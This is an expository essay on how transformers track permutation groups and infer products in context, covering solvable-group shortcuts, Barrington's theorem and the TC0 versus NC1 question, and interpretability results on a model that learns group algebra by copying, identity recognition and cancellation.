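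$S_3$ takes two counts, the second of which depends on the first. Every permutation in $S_3$ is some number of turns, each of which applies 231, followed or not by a flip, which applies 213. For example, 132 is one turn and a flip, and 321 is two turns and a flip. A flip reverses the direction of all the turns after it until the next flip. Here is the calculation for the eight permutations from the earlier example:

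| Permutation | 213 | 132 | 231 | 213 | 321 | 132 | 213 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips before it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Turns with direction | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

The last row adds up to 1, and the number of flips, seven, is odd. The product is therefore one turn and a flip, or 132, as before. One layer can count the flips before each position, and the next can add up the turns with their directions and reduce the total mod 3. This is the parallel algorithm for $S_3$. The parity-associative models that Li and colleagues found used its first step but not its second.

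A group is solvable if we can break it down into commutative pieces in this way. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to every finite automaton whose monoid contains only solvable groups. It uses the same decomposition theorem as Yang and colleagues, but its chain includes counters as well as memories that inputs can reset, and copying needs only the memories.

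For an automaton with $q$ states and an input of length $T$, they prove the following, where $O$ means at most a constant times the expression:

| Automaton | Depth | MLP width |
|---|---|---|
| Any | $O(\log T)$ | $O(q^2)$ |
| Only solvable groups | $O(q^2 \log q)$ | $q^{O(2^q)} + 2^{O(q \log q)}\,T$ |
| Moving left and right along a line with two ends | 2 | $O(T)$ |

The first result uses the associative algorithm. The second gives a depth that doesn't grow with input length, but its general construction is impractical. For $q = 6$, as in $S_3$, $q^2 \log_2 q$ is about 93, whereas $\log_2 T$ is only about 20 when $T$ is a million. Special constructions can be much shallower, as the two-layer method for $S_3$ shows. The third result also improves on the general construction, by finding the last time the automaton reached either end of the line.

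These theorems allow a different network for each length $T$, so they don't guarantee that a network trained on one length will work on another. When Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many automata, the models learned shortcuts but generalised poorly to unseen lengths. Li and colleagues' models also generalised poorly to unseen lengths. Yang and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, requires one network to handle every length, which is one reason their models can do less.

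### Why five objects may be harder than three

$S_5$ is not solvable because its subgroup of 60 even permutations does not break down into commutative pieces. The counting method therefore fails, and a 1986 theorem by Barrington suggests that no other constant-depth method will work.

Barrington's idea is to make permutations do logic. Let $x$ and $y$ each be 0 or 1, and consider the product

$$a^x\, b^y\, a^{-x}\, b^{-y}.$$

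If either $x$ or $y$ is 0, the factors cancel to the identity. If both are 1, the product is $aba^{-1}b^{-1}$, which differs from the identity when $a$ and $b$ do not commute. The product therefore computes "$x$ and $y$".

To build larger formulas, we must use this result as an input to another such product. In $S_5$, take $a = 23451$ and $b = 31524$, each a single cycle of all five objects. Then $aba^{-1}b^{-1} = 35214$, which is also a cycle of all five, so we can nest the construction as often as we like. Each level of nesting multiplies the length of the product by four, so a formula of logarithmic depth becomes a product of polynomial length. In a solvable group, however, repeated nesting eventually leaves only the identity.

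Tracking $S_5$ is therefore as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. TC⁰ is the corresponding class for constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Liu and colleagues prove that if an automaton's monoid contains a non-solvable group, no transformer with constant depth, width polynomial in $T$ and $O(\log T)$ bits of precision can simulate it for all large $T$, unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

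Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but the question still appears to be open in December 2026. This could change quickly, because AI systems have settled many problems in complexity theory this autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, but none separates TC⁰ from NC¹. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, adds that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes lower bounds from late November, but they concern other questions, such as the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but that would not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

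A separation would have little effect on models of ordinary size. The associative algorithm needs only about 20 layers for a million permutations of five objects, and many language models have more layers than that. Limited depth therefore doesn't explain why pretrained models stop tracking the objects correctly after three or four swaps. Their training is a more likely reason.

### Is joining tokens like multiplying in a monoid?

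Chen and colleagues compare joining tokens to non-invertible multiplication and suggest that large models might sort text into similar classes. The analogy is correct as far as inverses go. In the free monoid of all strings, only the empty string has an inverse, because adding tokens never shortens a string.

The analogy fails for the mechanism they propose, which deals with multiplication that loses information. Mod 15, multiplying by 3 sends both 4 and 14 to 12, so the product doesn't determine the starting number. Concatenation doesn't lose information in this way. If $uv = uw$, then $v = w$, because we can remove $u$ from the front of both strings.

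The classes are different too. In a general monoid, two elements belong to the same class, called a $\mathcal{J}$-class, if we can get each from the other by multiplying on the left and right. Mod 15, 3 and 12 share a class because $3 \times 4 = 12$ and $12 \times 4 = 3$. Now suppose two strings satisfy

$$u = x v y \quad\text{and}\quad v = x' u y'.$$

Neither string can be longer than the other, so all the added pieces are empty and $u = v$. Every class in the free monoid therefore has just one element. The class of a non-empty string $u$ is not a group, because $uu \neq u$. Chen and colleagues' local inverses and frequencies therefore do not apply here.

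For such groups to appear, the model must map strings to a finite set of values in a way that respects concatenation. Mathematicians call this a finite quotient. One example is replacing each string of numbers with its product mod 15. The strings "4 3" and "14 3" then have the same value, 12, and the class {3, 6, 9, 12} is again a group.

A finite quotient is necessary but not sufficient. The copying automaton and the flip-flop monoid both give finite quotients in which every group is trivial. In the flip-flop monoid, $a$ and $b$ share a class because $ab = b$ and $ba = a$, but each forms only a one-element group. A model that tracks overwritten variables could therefore sort its states into classes without needing local inverses.

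Long products mod 15 would test the suggestion better than ordinary text. The class of the running product depends only on whether any factor so far is a multiple of 3 and whether any is a multiple of 5, which a model can determine by retrieval. Finding the exact value within the class requires group composition. A large model might use both methods at once, and researchers could corrupt the class and the value within it separately to see which parts of the model determine each.

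## A model that both copies and reasons about algebra

Networks that add by rotation need each token to have a fixed meaning, because the embedding stores each number's angle. An induction head only needs to detect which tokens are equal. Todd and colleagues trained transformers on a task between these two cases. Every sequence obeys the laws of a group, but the letters stand for different elements from one sequence to the next, so the model must work out new products from the facts in the sequence. The trained model copies an answer when it can and otherwise uses methods that depend on algebraic laws.

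### The task

To make a sequence, Todd and colleagues choose one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total and randomly assign each element its own letter. They then write out 200 products, such as "pe=a", separated by commas. The training groups are the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements, which work like addition mod 3 to mod 10, and the symmetry groups of the equilateral triangle, the square and the regular pentagon. The symmetry groups are non-commutative, and the triangle's is also called $S_3$.

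The examples below use addition mod 5, with these letters:

| Letter | f | e | n | p | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In one sequence, "pe=a" means 3+1=4. In the next, p might stand for 0 or for a reflection of a square. There are about 29 billion ways to label the elements of a ten-element group with different letters from a set of 16, so the model cannot store a table for each one.

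The main model has four layers with eight heads each and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Given enough facts, it gets nearly every product right, even when neither the queried product nor its swapped version appears earlier in the sequence. It needs more facts for larger groups, about 200 for the pentagon's group compared with 75 to 100 for the triangle's and square's.

### Five methods that could give the answer

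Todd and colleagues considered five methods and built a test set for each. The table gives the model's accuracy on 400 sequences from each set.

| Method | What the sequence contains, for the query "xy=" | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The fact xy=z | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | The swapped fact yx=z | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | A fact that shows x or y to be the identity | 99% | 100% |
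| Cancellation | Facts that rule out the other answers | 97% | 92% |
| Associative composition | Three facts that together imply the answer | 60% | 57% |

The last three sets leave out both the queried fact and its swapped version, so neither kind of copying can solve them.

They also wrote a program for each method to find how many ordinary queries it could answer. They applied the programs in the order shown and counted only the queries that the earlier ones had left unsolved. These figures are averages over sequences of different lengths:

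| Method | Random queries | Queries that copying cannot solve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 67.9% | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All five programs | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The model | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The programs show only what each method could achieve, so Todd and colleagues intervened on the model's activations to find out what the model does.

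### One head does the copying

They first looked for heads that copy. They patched each head's output at the final "=" from a sequence where exact copying works into one where copying is impossible, and measured the change in the probability of the copied answer. Head 3.6, in the last layer (layers are numbered from 0), raised this probability by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08.

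Head 3.6 attends to the answer in the earlier copy of the fact and raises that letter's logit. Todd and colleagues compare it to an induction head, though it has to match both letters before the "=".

The same head does the commutative copying. If "pe=a" is missing but "ep=a" is present, the head attends to the "=" and the answer in "ep=a" and raises the score for "a". The average effect is smaller, at 0.48, and again no other head has a strong effect. When both versions are present, the head attends to the exact match, "pe=a".

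Ignoring the order of the letters reliably gives the right answer only if the two elements commute. Todd and colleagues tested the model using only the three non-commutative groups and gave it only the swapped fact. The letter that head 3.6 raised most was right 32.5% of the time, but 97% of the time it was the letter the head attended to most. Two different elements commute in 40% of cases in the triangle's group, 57% in the square's and 33% in the pentagon's, so a head that copied regardless of order would be right about this often.

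The head also copies planted errors. In one sequence that contained the true fact "ck=f", Todd and colleagues inserted the false fact "kc=j" and then had the model complete "kc=". The head attended to both answers and raised the scores of both letters.

### Recognising the identity

Here is a sequence that copying cannot solve:

$$\texttt{pf=p, ee=n, ae=f, fa=}$$

The first fact implies that f is the identity, so the answer is a. Similarly, in ordinary addition, 3+0=3 implies that 0+4=4. One such fact is enough in a group, because only the identity can leave an element unchanged. The inference can fail in a monoid. For example, 2×4=2 in multiplication mod 6, but 4 is not the identity.

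The model combines two steps. Head 3.1 raises both letters in the query, f and a. Head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier facts that contain the identity and lowers f, which leaves a as the answer.

Todd and colleagues tested each step separately. They found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates queries containing the identity from other queries, regardless of the letters or the group. When they added a multiple of this direction on 5,000 queries without an identity, the model answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time. It gave both letters nearly equal logits, as expected if only the first step were active.

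They then also planted a false identity fact. For example, if the query is "pe=", the false fact "pn=n" makes p look like the identity, so the altered model should answer e. The model gave the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time when the false fact made the left-hand letter look like the identity, and the left-hand letter 79.6% of the time in the reverse case. Subtracting the direction instead of adding it restored the correct product in 97% of the sequences with a false identity fact. These results are strong evidence for the two-step account, because each intervention produced a specific answer that the account predicted.

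They also show a problem with ablation. Head 3.6 promotes the letter it finds when it copies but suppresses the identity's letter in identity queries. Removing the head would therefore damage both skills, and averaging its copying score over both kinds of query could hide both roles.

### Ruling out the other answers

In a group, $xy$ and $xz$ are different whenever $y$ and $z$ are. Each element therefore appears exactly once in every row and column of the multiplication table. This is the cancellation law, and it can identify an answer by elimination:

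$$\texttt{pf=p, ee=n, ae=f, pp=e, pn=f, pe=}$$

The facts that begin with p have the answers p, e and f, so the answer to "pe=" cannot be any of these. The facts with e in second place have the answers n and f, which also rules out n. The letters that appear in facts with p or e are p, e, f, n and a, so only a is left. This is correct, since 3+1=4. No earlier fact has a as its answer, so a head that copies answers could not have supplied it.

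The method needs two sets, the letters in the group and the letters to rule out. The model learns the first set partly because it has to predict the second letter of every fact. After "p", any letter from the same group can follow, and the model gives nearly equal logits to all the letters it has seen with "p". In 2,000 sequences, its top-ranked letters at this point were always exactly the group members that had appeared so far.

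Several heads contribute to the second set. Head 3.2 puts 74% of its attention on the answers of facts with the same first letter as the query, and head 3.4 puts 57% on the answers of facts with the same second letter. Both heads lower the logits of the letters they attend to. Olsson and colleagues found similar heads in larger models, with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores.

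Sudoku has the same rule for rows and columns. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that many middle-layer heads in a Sudoku transformer attend mainly to a single box, band or stack of the grid. This pattern would suit elimination but does not prove that the heads perform it.

To test whether the algebra model uses the two sets, Todd and colleagues looked for the part of its activations that represents each one. Suppose one sequence has the group letters f, e, n, p and a. A second has f, e, n, a and k, and its facts rule out all of these except k. If we move only the representation of the group's letters from the first sequence into the second, the answer should change from k to p, the only letter in the first set that the second sequence does not rule out.

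The researchers trained a projection to find a subspace of the activations with this effect. A 16-dimensional subspace of the last attention layer's output, matching the 16 letters in the vocabulary, gave the predicted answer 99.9% of the time. A different 16-dimensional subspace worked nearly as well for the letters to rule out, but only when they excluded identity queries from training. With them included, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, and almost all the failures involved an identity fact. The model therefore seems to handle identity queries by a separate mechanism.

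The intervention was trained to produce the predicted answers, so its high accuracy is less surprising than it would be for an intervention chosen in advance. But the same training failed at most other places in the model, and neither part could replace the other. This is good evidence that the last attention layer represents the two sets separately.

Cancellation could also correct some of the copying head's errors. Suppose the query is "xy=" and the sequence contains "yx=w", so head 3.6 raises w. If the sequence also contains "xu=w" for some other letter u, w cannot be the answer, and head 3.2 would lower it.

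### Associativity is the weak point

The fifth method combines several products, as in this example:

$$\texttt{ee=n, en=p, ep=a, nn=}$$

Since n is ee, associativity gives

$$nn = (ee)n = e(en) = ep = a.$$

With numbers, the facts 1+1=2, 1+2=3 and 1+3=4 imply that 2+2=4. Of the five methods, this is the closest to how the state-tracking models compose permutations, because it requires using the result of one product to compute another.

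The model's accuracy on such sequences was 60% with 50 facts and fell to 40% with 200. Other versions of the model with at least 512 dimensions and various numbers of layers and heads scored between 52% and 88% on this test, but all of them scored above 93% on ordinary queries without copying. A model can evidently do well on the task as a whole without reliable associative reasoning. Two versions with fewer dimensions did not learn the task well.

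Even the 60% may not come from associativity. In the example, "en=p" rules out p, leaving e, n and a among the letters seen so far. A model that guessed at random among them would be right a third of the time without combining any facts. Todd and colleagues did not trace an associative mechanism in the model.

This affects how much of the model's behaviour the five programs explain. On queries that copying cannot solve, they come within 2.6 percentage points of the model's accuracy, but that figure counts every query that associativity could solve. Identity recognition and cancellation, the two methods with causal evidence, cover only 67.8% of the queries that copying cannot solve, while the model answers 87.3% correctly. If the model solves about 60% of the associative cases, that accounts for another 10 points and leaves about 9 unexplained. This estimate is rough, and guessing after a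 partial elimination could account for some of the remainder.

### The order in which the skills appear

The skills appeared in the same order in repeated training runs:

1. The model learns where "=" and the commas go.
2. It learns which letters belong to the same group and begins to raise both letters of the query. The second habit alone gives about 50% accuracy on identity queries, because one of the two letters is always right.
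3. Its loss drops sharply as it learns to copy exact facts, and then swapped ones.
4. It improves gradually on identity and cancellation queries at the same time.
5. It begins to solve some associative queries.

Todd and colleagues suggest that identity recognition and cancellation improve together because both require making letters from earlier facts less likely to be predicted. They also think these skills build on copying. This is plausible because a head must find an earlier answer to make it less likely, just as it must to copy it. But the evidence only concerns when the model learns each skill. A stronger test would prevent the model from learning to copy, as the Hapax experiment did for language models, and check whether it still learned cancellation.

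Making copying less useful helped the model learn the other methods. When each sequence contained only one group, facts repeated often and the model was slowest to generalise to queries that copying could not solve. Sequences with several groups gave a higher training loss, but the model generalised sooner and usually better.

### Groups and other structures not used in training

The model was also nearly perfect on the three groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training, including on queries that copying could not solve. One of these groups, the quaternion group, is non-commutative.

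Structures that obey fewer laws give a better idea of which laws the model uses:

| Structure | What it guarantees | Accuracy when copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Semigroup | Associativity | Good |
| Quasigroup | Cancellation | At most about 50% |
| Magma | No laws | Near zero |

A magma is any set with a binary operation. The operation need not obey any law, so no method could reliably infer a missing product from the known ones. The near-zero score is therefore not a failure of reasoning, except that a model should ideally not rule out answers using a law that doesn't hold.

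The quasigroup result is more informative. In a quasigroup, as in a group, each element appears once in every row and column of the table, but the operation need not be associative. Overall accuracy was poor, but accuracy on queries that cancellation could solve reached 100% with about 50 facts. The model can therefore use cancellation outside groups, where some of its other methods may fail.

A particular semigroup can have an identity, commuting elements or other regularities, so a model that is weak at associativity may still succeed on it. This result therefore does not show which method the model used.

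### How this differs from both rules

All four methods with causal evidence begin by retrieving facts that share letters with the query. Copying then raises the model's score for the retrieved answer. Commutative copying does the same with a looser match, so it counts as copying under the broader definition given earlier. Cancellation does not count as copying, because the right answer may be a letter that no head retrieved as an answer.

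The model uses relations between facts to narrow down the missing entry in a table. It does not follow the composition rule as defined here, which uses a fixed table. It can answer "pe=" without working out that p stands for 3, and Todd and colleagues found none of the geometric number representations that networks develop when tokens keep their meanings.

This makes one of the earlier tests less useful. Renaming digits distinguishes copying from using a memorised table, but every method here still works when the letters are renamed. In the cancellation example, replacing a with k throughout changes the answer to k. Asking for an unseen product still distinguishes copying from reasoning.

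The task also requires only single products, so success does not show that the model could maintain the running product of a long sequence. The model's weakness on associative queries is some reason to doubt that it could.

### Does the same happen in other models?

The main results come from one small transformer trained only on algebra, although other runs learned similar skills. As of December 2026, no replication or test of this exact task on a pretrained language model appears to have been published. Related studies examine whether models use different methods when the tokens' meanings change.

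Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. The model sees one example of the form ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and must choose the third. If the example is "k m m" and the new tokens are "r t", the answer is t, because the example follows the ABB rule. To test whether the model represented the rule separately from the tokens, Li and Webb took the activation at the example's third token, subtracted the average activation for one rule and added the average for the other. They then counted how often the model's answer switched.

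The answer switched 98% of the time in models trained on data where any token could play either role. In models trained with each token always in the same role, the answer almost never switched, although these models were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts. This supports the view that changing the tokens' meanings pushes models towards more abstract methods. Li and Webb found similar signs of an abstract rule in networks without attention, so the training data seems to matter more than the architecture.

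*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in questions about order, such as which of two countries has more people. For familiar orderings, language models were more accurate when the two items were further apart in the ordering, as if they compared positions on a stored scale. For new orderings given in the prompt, they were less accurate when the items were further apart, as expected if they linked the facts step by step. Fifteen of 18 models showed both effects. The researchers call the step-by-step strategy algebraic, but it applies the transitive law to an ordering rather than multiplying elements.

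*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) provides the closest evidence about the internal workings of pretrained models. Wessel used the same ABA and ABB patterns to study a circuit with three kinds of heads. The first kind converts tokens into roles such as A and B, the second does induction over the roles, and the third retrieves the token that has the predicted role.

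Gemma 2-2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Copying the outputs of all three kinds of heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. In a prompt with no examples, copying the outputs of 16 heads of the second and third kinds raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Wessel concludes that the circuit is already in the weights and that examples mainly strengthen its signal. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B gave similar results.

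Pretrained models can therefore apply a rule to tokens whose roles they learn only from the prompt. But the answer in these patterns is always one of the two tokens in the query, as in an identity query, so the task does not require elimination or an operation table. The mechanism can also vary between models. Li and Webb's small transformers developed heads of the first kind but applied the rule by rotating the token representations at the final position instead of using the other two kinds of heads.
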